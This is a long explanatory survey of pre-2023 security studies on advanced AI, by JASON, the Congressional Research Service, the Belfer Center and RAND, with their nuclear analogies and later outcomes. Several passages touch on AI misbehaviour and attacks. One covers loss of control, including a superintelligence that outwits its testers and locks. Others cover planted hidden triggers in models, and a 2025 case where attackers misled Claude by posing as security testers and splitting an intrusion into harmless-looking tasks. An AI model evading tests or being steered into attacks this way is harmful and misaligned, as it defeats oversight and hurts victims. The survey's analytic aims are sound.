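# Security studies before 2023 that took transformative AI and catastrophic accidents seriously

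## What security analysts said about advanced AI before 2023

Security studies is the study of war, deterrence and the threats that states pose to one another. From about 2016, researchers in the field, many of them in American universities, think tanks and government offices, wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI). They focused mostly on tools, such as software that sorts drone footage, predicts when an aircraft engine will fail or steers a boat without a crew. Few asked what would happen if AI matched or exceeded human abilities in all areas, or if a military system failed in a way that its owners could not stop.

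A few security studies before 2023 took transformative AI and catastrophic accidents seriously. Harvard's Belfer Center compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2017. In 2018, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked for the Pentagon, examined AI and nuclear war, and a group at Oxford published a research agenda for the governance of AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published reports on military accidents, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied AI accidents more broadly from 2019. Judging how unusual these studies were requires comparing them with other work from the time and distinguishing some terms that analysts often conflated.

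### Terms

Narrow AI is software built for a particular task. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 but could do nothing except play Go. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, has roughly the breadth of human ability, so a single system could learn to plan a convoy, draft a treaty and run a chemistry experiment. It was hypothetical for analysts writing in 2017.

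Security analysts took the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks, largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system that could outdo every military command, laboratory and trading firm at once would qualify, but AlphaGo does not, because it is far better than people at only one game.

The Oxford agenda defines transformative AI by its effects, as any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Narrow software that let one state find all of a rival's hidden missiles would count, since it would change the balance of power between them.

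An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives an example. In January 2018, a Tesla with its autopilot engaged hit a parked fire engine at 65 miles per hour, in large part because the driver trusted the system and did not intervene. The briefing acknowledges that the car was automated but "not necessarily an AI system." Researchers have also put tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit sign. If an enemy did this on a real road, the crash would be an attack rather than an accident.

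Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Narrow AI would be enough to cause it, for example if two opposing swarms of armed drones fought too fast for any commander to call them off.

### The JASON report

JASON is a group of scientists that advises the US government on technical questions. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it explicitly about general AI. The office wrote in its statement of work that the military had to "develop the science base for general machine intelligence", and asked four questions about how far that science had come. Seven of the seventeen briefings that JASON heard that summer had general or human-level AI in their titles.

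The resulting report, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is mostly about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large data sets. It has long chapters on how such networks learn and which chips run them best. The panel answered the four questions in a two-page appendix. Outside the appendix, the report discusses general AI only in a little over a page of the introduction, some passing remarks, two of the eleven findings and one of the six recommendations, which was to keep the Pentagon's portfolio in general AI "modest".

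Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned that AI might threaten human survival. The panel replied that to most computer scientists such claims "seem at best uninformed". It argued that recent progress had come one domain at a time, with "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and that a study panel of prominent AI researchers known as AI100 had found no imminent threat to humankind. Both grounds concern timing, not what a general AI would do once built. The panel did write that general AI would matter to the Pentagon if it advanced significantly, but thought this "so self-evident that it needs little elucidation" and did not elaborate.

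This argument was weaker than it sounded, even as a claim about timing, and the panel had evidence against it. The panel called the successes of neural networks since 2010 "unforeseen" and noted that the technique had long been a backwater. It quoted a 1997 New York Times article that had treated a computer Go champion as a future sign of machine intelligence "as good as the real thing". The panel concluded from AlphaGo's victory that a machine could win without general cognition, but it could equally have concluded that experts are poor judges of which techniques will stall. It also considered a street scene with an accordion player and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. No machine could then discuss such a question, but the panel allowed that deep learning might manage it, given a large enough record of human behaviour. Something close to that happened in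 the 2020s, when deep learning on enormous data sets produced general-purpose models. The panel had thought that deep learning might affect general AI "only modestly".

The panel was far more worried about unreliable software. It described a well-known experiment in which an image classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers used the network's own mathematics to calculate which small change to each pixel would push the picture most directly towards the category "gibbon". These changes look like random noise to a person. When they are added at a weight of 0.007, the picture still looks like a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The panel believed that such errors will always exist and that nobody can find them all, because these networks have millions of learned parameters and work in a space with very many dimensions. Commercial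 users might tolerate them, but the panel judged them "likely intolerable" in military systems. It urged the Pentagon to help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, with methods for testing and verification.

### The Congressional Research Service report

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) summarises expert opinion for legislators, so its report is a fair guide to mainstream views. Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow, wrote the first version in April 2018. Kelley Sayler, a CRS analyst, updated it, and new editions appeared in 2019 and 2020. The report focuses throughout on military uses of AI, including intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons. It then covers the obstacles to buying these systems and the efforts of China and Russia. The 39-page November 2020 edition has about seven pages on foreign competitors and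 about four on the unpredictability and opacity of AI systems.

"Artificial Intelligence and National Security", Kelley Sayler's report for the Congressional Research Service, gives general AI one sentence, which says experts "generally agree" that it is "many decades" away. The November 2019 edition does not mention superintelligence. The only source cited for the forecast is a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council. Between editions, Sayler updated the figures for the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending, which rose from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million for 2020 and $2.5 billion for 2021 (the last figure includes autonomy). The forecast stayed the same, and it seems nobody checked whether the experts still agreed. In the 2020 edition, a new footnote even left the forecast's "Ibid." pointing to a different publication, apparently by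 accident.

Other official bodies took much the same view. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on the subject, described AI's abilities to date as "narrow and deep" in its final report. Opinion has since changed considerably. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for general AI its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony from a RAND researcher, listed loss of control among the contingencies for which the US government should have plans ready. A year after the China commission's report, DefenseScoop (2025) described a defence bill that would require a Pentagon steering group to study the technologies that could lead to general AI, roughly the job that JASON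 had thought deserved modest effort.

### The Office of Net Assessment's summer study

The Belfer Center's report, which judged most reports on AI and security too conservative, described a 2016 summer study by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment as the only earlier government study to consider long-term effects. The office was a small unit that compared American military strength with that of rivals over long periods. Little else about the study, including what it concluded, appears to be public.

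This study is easy to confuse with the summer study on autonomy that the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, published in June 2016. The board's study is public, and the board had finished gathering information for it by August 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

### Three ways to take AI seriously

An analyst can take AI seriously by expecting transformative effects, expecting catastrophic accidents, or reasoning about superintelligence, and people who do one of these often do not do the others. It would therefore be wrong to call JASON and CRS complacent and credit the Belfer Center and its successors with foresight.

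Hoadley and Sayler reported that a "sizeable contingent" of experts expected AI to revolutionise warfare. One of them, Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University, thought it might "alter the immutable nature of war". The forecasts in that part of the report concern faster decisions, better information and large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. None of them requires general AI.

JASON's panel was alarmed about failures but nearly contemptuous of talk of extinction. CRS also warned Congress about several kinds of accident. Copies of the same software can all fail at once in the same way, whereas people make mistakes individually and in different ways. Systems that each pose little risk can pose a large one when they interact, and an arms race would make this worse. Combat might speed up until machines acted faster than people could decide, "potentially resulting in a loss of human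 control in warfare". Unpredictable systems deployed near an adversary's might cause an escalation that neither side wanted. An analyst can hold all these views and still believe that general AI is many decades away.

Analysts reason about superintelligence, rather than just mention it, when they work out what such a system might do, who might build it and what a government could do beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), a study from The Hague, gave a section to narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, which is more than CRS ever did. But a definition gives a defence ministry nothing to act on. Analysts can also reason about superintelligence without worrying about accidents, since they can think of it mainly as a prize that a rival might win.

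The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone who fears that software will misread a radar screen will ask for more testing and for people who can intervene. Those measures may do little against a system that is better than its testers at everything, including passing tests. "Loss of control" covers both dangers, so two analysts who use the phrase may mean different events.

### How to tell whether a study had influence

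The first thing to look for is a study's reach, meaning who read and cited it. Reach is the easiest measure to document and the easiest to overrate. Sayler's 2019 edition cites the Belfer study for the observation that image recognition can pick out cats in online videos as well as terrorists in drone footage. The citation shows that CRS had the study, but it leaves out the views on general AI in it. JASON's report reached different readers through accounts that emphasised different parts of it. The Federation of American Scientists, whose researcher Steven Aftergood first publicised the report, discussed the problems with reliability. Motherboard put the reassuring half in its headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

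Greg Allen, who co-wrote the Belfer study, also wrote an introduction to AI that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center published in April 2020. An author with that kind of access may do more to spread a study's ideas than many citations would, though access alone does not show which of his ideas he brought with him.

Uptake means that somebody adopted a recommendation, which is hard to establish when the recommended action could have had other causes. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center is an example. In 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group under Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, recommended that the Pentagon set up a center for AI. Hoadley wrote in April 2018 that the department had not done so. By November 2019 the center existed, and Sayler reported that it had a six-year budget of $1.75 billion. Between the recommendation and the center's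 creation, however, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Project Maven, a Pentagon team that applied image recognition to drone footage, had gone from launch to a working prototype in combat within eight months. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 had named AI as a key technology for future wars. Any of these might have led the Pentagon to create such a center without the board's recommendation.

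Advisers also tend to interview the officials they advise, so they may recommend what those officials already intend to do. Several groups often propose the same thing in the same year. The influence of advice to do little is even harder to trace. If the Pentagon spent modestly on general AI after 2017, it may have been following JASON's advice, or it may never have planned to spend more.

Better evidence that a study caused a policy would be an official document that cites the study as the reason for a measure, or an account by someone who was present when the decision was made. A proposal so specific that nobody else was making it would also be persuasive evidence if it later appeared in policy with its details intact. Without such evidence, one can claim only that a policy agrees with a recommendation.

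## The Belfer Center's 2017 comparison of AI with nuclear weapons

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. It has the same title as the Congressional Research Service report but looks much further ahead. The client was Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Matheny explained in a later Harvard talk, transcribed in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that IARPA has no researchers of its own. It pays universities, companies and national laboratories for work that takes five to ten years to produce results, and it looks for problems that may become serious in ten years even if nobody prioritises them yet. Before funding a programme, its staff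 ask under what conditions they would regret having created the technology.

Allen and Chan argued that AI would change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. Machine learning had advanced much faster than expected over the previous five years, and they reported that most experts thought the pace would hold or increase. One of their examples was a program running on a $35 computer that had beaten a former Air Force pilot in a combat simulator.

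"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" predicted that the military effects of AI would come partly from falling prices. A drone that can deliver parcels over long distances could also give a weak state or a terrorist group a precision weapon. The paper described a cheap drone with the range of a Canada goose, which can fly 1,500 miles in under a day, and raised the question of how an aircraft carrier and its escorts would cope with millions of them carrying explosives. In intelligence work, AI would help analysts sort data but would also make convincing forgeries cheap to produce. In the economy, it might bring a new industrial revolution in which population mattered less to national power, so that a small country with an edge in AI could rival much larger ones. Heavy automation might also bring rich countries something like the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that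 live on oil money to neglect citizens whose work they do not need.

### The method

To work out what the US government should do, Allen and Chan looked at four earlier technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech. They rated each on five dimensions: how destructive it could be, how much it cost, how complex it was, how far its civil and military uses overlapped, and how hard it was to spy on or monitor a rival's work. They then scored how well the government had managed each technology against three goals: keeping the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful use and limiting catastrophic risk.

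Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive, but their other properties help governments control them. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants, a lot of money and rare skills. Few states have managed it, and no terrorist group has. Satellites and inspectors can find many of the plants, and sensors around the world detect nuclear tests. Civil nuclear power overlaps with weapons work, but a power station's fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb.

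AI has few of these natural controls. Allen and Chan rated its destructive potential as high, and its cost and complexity as varied but potentially low. They also rated it high for the overlap between civil and military uses and for the difficulty of monitoring. If a dangerous technology is cheap and simple, many people can acquire it. If it is also useful in ordinary business, a government cannot ban it without heavy losses, and if rivals can hide their work, no state can be sure that the others are keeping an agreement. From these ratings, they concluded that AI could be a "worst-case scenario" in terms of how hard it would be to manage, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

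The three goals on the scorecard can conflict, because a policy that promotes peaceful use of a technology can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for power and research. India later made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

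A more basic limitation of the method is that all four technologies transformed warfare or seemed likely to, so comparing AI with them cannot show whether AI would do the same. A fairer sample would have included disappointments, such as the nuclear-powered bomber that President Kennedy cancelled in 1961 after the United States had spent about $1 billion on it. The comparison is more useful for asking what governments tend to get wrong when a technology turns out to matter.

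### The five lessons

The first lesson is that radical technological change leads to radical policy ideas. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. Some prominent Americans later favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal. Allen and Chan expected governments to consider equally extreme measures for AI, and some to adopt them. This prediction has held up well. In October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, and two years later the commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI.

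The second lesson is that countries cannot always avoid arms races but can manage them. Allen and Chan's example is an 1899 treaty that banned attacks from the air but did not prevent the bombing of the First World War. They thought military AI would be as irresistible as aircraft, and that a general ban was unrealistic. The example is weaker than it looks, because the treaty was only a five-year moratorium, which the major powers let lapse in 1904.

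The third lesson is that government must both promote and restrain commercial technology. In 1946 Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them, and the copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that shot down American and allied aircraft in the Korean War.

The fourth lesson, on safety, has the most detailed evidence. Allen and Chan found that safety improved in all four cases when the government created formal safety organisations and gave them enough money, skilled staff and the authority to win bureaucratic fights.

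The fifth lesson is that a country's interests change along with the technology. The United States developed biological weapons during the Cold War, then gave them up in 1969. Allen and Chan attribute this reversal to the falling cost and complexity of such weapons. A country that already has nuclear weapons gains little from a cheap alternative that poorer enemies can copy. This lesson is in some tension with the second, because it shows a great power abandoning a class of weapons out of self-interest. If AI weapons are potentially cheap, as Allen and Chan thought, the United States might have had similar reasons to restrain some of them.

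### The nuclear safety record

Allen and Chan used the history of nuclear weapons to show how long it can take to adopt known safety measures. American engineers often knew how to make the weapons safer a decade or more before the armed forces made the changes.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a nuclear weapons safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

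Sandia developed a much safer design in 1972. It puts the detonation circuit behind a "strong link", a switch that closes only when it receives a particular signal, which a crash or fire is extremely unlikely to imitate. The circuit also contains a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that a fire destroys before the strong link fails. The first bombs with this design entered service in 1977, but in 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only slightly more than half of the stockpile had it. Only about a quarter had a newer kind of high explosive that is much less likely to go off in an accident. The older kind had exploded when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium at both sites.

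The delay was partly due to money, which the services often preferred to spend on new weapons. Commanders also needed their weapons to work whenever the president ordered an attack, and every additional lock or switch might fail in a war.

The study's contrasting example is the submarine fleet, which had a far better safety record. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear reactor programme from 1949 to 1982 while also holding a post in the civilian atomic agency. He approved reactor designs, interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, and could go directly to Congress when the Navy's leaders disagreed with him. By the Navy's account, none of its reactors has ever had an accident. The Navy did lose the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed. It responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that inspects and certifies everything that keeps water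 out of the hull, and has not lost a certified submarine since.

This is good evidence that authority matters more than a general culture of caution, because the Navy was much less careful where nobody had Rickover's powers. It did not put coded locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, about thirty years after Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

It is harder to show that safety organisations caused the improvement in every case. Governments often create these organisations after a disaster, while also making other changes. Bomber accidents with nuclear weapons became rarer after 1968 largely because the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The naval example is also hard to copy. The Navy owned all its reactors and could refuse to put one to sea, but no American official in 2017 had the power to stop a company from releasing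 an AI model.

### Superintelligence in the study

Allen and Chan wrote about superintelligence in three places. The first is the AI profile, where they explain why they rated the technology's destructive potential as high. They wrote that AI would at least strengthen autonomous weapons and espionage, and that, according to "speculative but plausible" hypotheses, general AI, and especially superintelligence, was "a potentially existential threat to humanity". JASON's panel had called such fears uninformed a few months earlier. Allen and Chan considered the hypotheses plausible enough to count in a rating, but did not say they were correct.

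The second passage is a paragraph on Nick Bostrom under the first lesson, which discusses radical policy. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain enough power to dominate the world, and that a system with badly chosen goals might be impossible to correct. His argument helps explain why governments might consider measures that would otherwise seem absurd.

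The third is a scenario in which one country's lead in AI reinforces itself. A country with better AI could do research faster, including research on AI, and so pull further ahead of its rivals. An American policymaker who read only this passage, which treats superintelligence as a prize, would conclude that the United States should hurry. Bostrom's second argument, however, suggests that hurrying could be disastrous for the winner as well.

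The study places general AI decades away, which was a common view in 2017. That estimate now looks too long, because within six years people were using a single model to write software, summarise contracts and explain chemistry, though experts disagreed about whether to call it general AI.

None of Allen and Chan's eleven recommendations addresses superintelligence, though the long-term strategic analysis they request could later include it. In the first seven, they recommend war games, that long-term analysis, research spending, tools for attacking and defending AI systems, more basic research, a survey of commercial AI that the military could use, and more money for In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies. The last four concern catastrophic risk and cover treaties, safety organisations, fail-safe technology and forgery.

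Their client may not have wanted more, since in the Harvard talk Matheny worried less about "Skynet", the killer computer in the *Terminator* films, than about "digital Flubber", named after the unruly rubber in a Disney comedy. Matheny meant machines that do the wrong thing because programmers specified the task poorly or sensors fed them bad data, and gave automated stock trading and power grids as examples. The two fears overlap, because a poorly specified goal is also central to Bostrom's argument, but they differ in that people can switch off a trading program.

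### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Critics of the comparison point out that a stolen bomb is only one weapon, while a thief can copy a stolen AI model onto as many computers as they can find. Allen and Chan made the same point when they rated the cost of AI as potentially low and warned that enemies would steal or replicate American military systems. Copies also share their defects, which is why the military AI analyst Paul Scharre warned of "mass fratricide" by autonomous weapons.

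Allen's view of costs soon shifted. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), written after four trips to China, Allen argued that computing power often limited AI performance and that the most advanced work increasingly depended on specialised chips. Most of the world's graphics processors, which researchers commonly used to train AI, came from the American designer NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and China had no major producer of its own. Advanced chips therefore became somewhat like the enriched uranium used in bombs, a scarce input that governments can try to control.

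The resemblance to nuclear weapons applies only to making a new model. Once a company has trained a model, it can publish it for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. The mixed ratings for cost and complexity were accurate, since building the best system became extremely expensive while using a slightly older one became cheap.

A second objection concerns who develops the technology. The US government controlled nuclear research by law from 1946, but Allen and Chan acknowledged at the start of their summary that companies and universities were making most of the advances in AI. In December 2018, Bing Xu, a co-founder of the Chinese company SenseTime, said that governments used to dominate technologies such as nuclear power and rockets and would not trust private companies with them. Xu said SenseTime was "very lucky" to be working on AI.

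In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that militaries might adopt commercial AI so quickly that the first to use it would gain only a small, short-lived advantage. If commercial AI instead proved hard to adapt for war, he argued, the countries that managed it first, probably the United States and China, would gain a larger and more lasting advantage. The nuclear comparison fits the second case better, though even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

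The third objection is that AI is not a weapon at all. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened it to electricity or the combustion engine and contrasted it with particular weapons, such as a nuclear device. Allen co-wrote the report with three others about a year after the Belfer study, and so put his name to one of the main criticisms of that study's best-known comparison. The two positions are compatible if the Belfer comparison is only about the size of the effects. Allen and Chan had listed nuclear weapons beside aircraft and computers, and computers have uses as general as those of electricity.

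The objection matters more for arms control. Inspectors can count warheads but not the uses of a technology like electricity. An agreement on AI would have to cover particular applications, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and the study's recommendation on treaties includes the question of which applications the United States should try to restrict.

The comparison is least helpful for superintelligence. A coded lock keeps a nuclear weapon safe because the weapon has no goals and cannot work out the code. Engineers could not rely on the same kind of lock for a system that was better than them at getting around it. Policymakers can learn a lot from nuclear history about neglected maintenance, slow bureaucracies and commanders who resist restrictions, but nobody in that history had to control a technology that could outthink them.

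*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, nevertheless revived the analogy in a stronger form. It proposed that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, much as nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. For this to work, each state would have to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence. Allen and Chan's rating for monitoring suggests that this would be difficult. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but cannot show which model is running inside or what it can do.

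### Press coverage and Chinese readers

The nuclear comparison gave the study much of its publicity. *Wired* covered it in July 2017 under the headline "AI Could Revolutionize War as Much as Nukes" (Simonite, 2017). The story opens with the aircraft treaty and quotes Allen as saying that militaries everywhere had found AI irresistible.

The Washington Times (2017) went further in August, opening with claims that AI was changing warfare as nuclear arms had and could ultimately destroy humanity. It quoted the sentence on superintelligence in full, then moved on to robot assassins and driverless car bombs. It also wrongly described AlphaGo as a South Korean program. A British company made AlphaGo, and its opponent was South Korean. Readers therefore saw the study's most speculative claim near the top, but would have had little idea that the authors thought general AI was decades away. Coverage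 of JASON's report had made the opposite error.

Some official readers in Washington took much less from the study. The Congressional Research Service, for example, cited it on image recognition. The study was also read in China, where government organisations routinely translated and analysed American think tank reports, as Allen reported in 2019. In September 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, published a white paper on AI security that summarised the Belfer study in one section. The white paper urged the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races between countries.

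The white paper drew on many other sources, so that advice should not be credited to Allen and Chan. Excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) trace public worries about intelligent machines from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in 1942, to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. But some Chinese officials and scholars did see the problem in terms similar to Allen and Chan's. A senior scholar at a Chinese military think tank told Allen privately that something like arms control would be desirable for AI in cybersecurity and robotics. The scholar thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor, which are three of the reasons for the "worst-case" rating.

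### What became of the safety recommendations

Recommendation 8 was that the National Security Council and the State Department study which AI applications the United States should seek to restrict by treaty. In the following years, American diplomats opposed a binding ban on autonomous weapons in United Nations talks. China announced its support for a ban in April 2018, but Allen found that China defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

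The US government preferred voluntary commitments. In February 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries later endorsed. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment was a treaty, but the second covered the kind of specific application that Allen and Chan had in mind. Matheny had told the Harvard audience that nuclear command was the last thing that should be automated, and had expressed surprise at how seldom the subject came up.

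Recommendation 9, the most important of the four, called on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to establish dedicated AI-safety organisations. The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and Allen later worked there as director of strategy and policy. But the center's main job was to get AI into use, and safety was one duty among many. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which directly addresses the risk of losing control. But Allen and Chan had argued from the nuclear record that staff and a budget made the difference, and a principle provides neither. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a larger office for data and AI.

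The National Security Agency (NSA) opened an AI Security Center in September 2023. It is the closest match in the intelligence agencies, but it focuses on protecting AI systems from theft and attack rather than on preventing accidents.

The US AI Safety Institute, the first American government body with AI safety in its name, was a civilian agency within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration announced it in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release, and that November it set up a task force on national security risks with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies. It had expert staff and useful access, but Congress had allotted it only up to $10 million for the year, and it could not block a release, so it had far less power over AI models than Rickover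 had over submarine reactors.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is still responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In December 2025 Congress passed a defence bill that gave the Pentagon until April 2026 to set up a steering group on general AI. The group is a committee of senior officials that studies future technology, so it is closer to the Belfer study's second recommendation, on long-term analysis, than to a safety organisation with its own engineers.

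The government adopted parts of Recommendation 9, mostly six or more years later and mainly in a civilian department that Allen and Chan had not named. Their report is a less likely cause than the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the British government's decision to found its own AI safety institute, which it announced in the same week as the American one.

Recommendation 10 was for DARPA, the Pentagon's main research agency, to fund work on fail-safe technology and on the trade-off between safety and performance. In August 2017, only a month after the study, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to develop ways of checking that vehicles and other machines that learn would keep behaving safely. DARPA must have planned it before the study came out. In 2019 DARPA began another programme on defending machine learning against deception, and IARPA began one on detecting hidden triggers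 that an attacker has planted in a model. Matheny had already described such attacks as a large part of IARPA's work on reliability. The recommendation was sensible and the agencies did what it proposed, but they were already working towards it.

The match is closest for Recommendation 11, which asked NIST and the NSA to explore technology against AI-enabled forgery. Allen and Chan proposed this a few months before the word "deepfake" came into use. A law of December 2020 directed NIST to support research on detecting such forgeries, and in 2024 NIST published a review of the main methods, including watermarks, records of a file's origin and software that looks for signs of fabrication. The NSA issued guidance in January 2025 on attaching a verifiable history to images and video. Both agencies did what the study recommended, but forged videos had by then become a public scandal, so lawmakers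 would have noticed them without the report. The forecast behind the recommendation was one of the study's best. Convincing fake audio and video did become cheap to make, and the countermeasures have not restored the trust people once had in recordings.

### The forecast about cyberattacks

Allen and Chan also predicted that money would replace skilled labour as the main limit on cyberattacks. They had in mind "advanced persistent threats", in which a group breaks into a network, hides there for months and steals information. Such operations used to need many experts, so only a few governments and criminal groups could run them on a large scale. If software could do the experts' work, an attacker could run more operations by buying more software. Allen and Chan expected these abilities to become largely automated and easy to buy on the black market.

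This looked premature for years, but evidence for it began to accumulate quickly in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand. The same report described a seller with little apparent technical skill who had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it to other criminals for between $400 and $1,200. This is very close to the market Allen and Chan had imagined.

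Anthropic described a more advanced case in November 2025. A group it believed had Chinese state backing used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The operators told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack.

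The same shift occurred in defence. In August 2025 DARPA finished a competition in which AI systems searched large programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, for work that would once have taken an expert days.

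Skill still mattered. In the Chinese case, people still chose the targets and decided when to go further, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work. The state-backed group behind the attack also had the experience to build the system that ran it. But the criminals in the August report needed much less expertise than earlier criminals did, and the forecast was largely right about ordinary theft and extortion.

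Allen and Chan did not foresee how much attackers would depend on commercial suppliers. They described a black market in finished tools, which nobody could recall once sold. In 2025, attackers often used a company's model on the company's own computers, where staff could watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as Anthropic did in these cases. An attacker who downloads a capable model and runs it privately faces no such supervision, so the limit is much closer to the one Allen and Chan predicted, the cost of the computers.

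## RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war

Allen and Chan had compared AI with nuclear weapons. Nine months later, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND examined how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), they argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no computer ever controlled a weapon. Geist is a historian of Russia who had turned to nuclear security, and Lohn is an engineer who works with machine learning. RAND paid for the work with donations and its own operating income.

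### The three workshops

Most of the evidence comes from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND's own researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May to imagine future conflicts. They started from four scenarios:

- Russia gains a large lead in nuclear arms after the collapse of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals.
- China builds up to parity with both countries.
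- Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours.

Nineteen people met in San Francisco on 25 May. Seven gave their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. The group included prominent AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts from the national laboratories. Fifteen people met in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Eight worked on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly on the policy side. Some came from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

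This is weak evidence for a forecast about 2040. The workshops can show which arguments specialists found plausible, but not how common each view was, and Geist and Lohn gave no counts. They also kept the participants' names secret, so readers cannot judge the selection. They acknowledged that the participants were "probably more interested in AI safety than is typical in their fields". People who expected AI to change little may therefore have been underrepresented.

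Some of the discussion anticipated later events. In San Francisco, several AI researchers suggested that governments might be able to control AI through its hardware, because only a few factories make the necessary chips. Many of the others were sceptical, but five years later the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. Two of the scenarios also came closer to reality. New START expired in February 2026, and outside estimates of China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2018 and 2025.

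### Assured retaliation and strategic stability

Assured retaliation is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with forces that survived it. If two rivals both have it, neither can gain by striking first, so each is safer when the other's weapons are hard to destroy. Accurate warheads have long threatened missiles in fixed silos, so the nuclear powers put many of their weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also rely heavily on launchers that move by road or rail.

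Geist and Lohn also used the term more broadly, for the Cold War policy of matching the response to the size of the attack. The United States needed this policy because nobody could be sure it would risk its own cities over a limited invasion of Europe. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, joked that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured.

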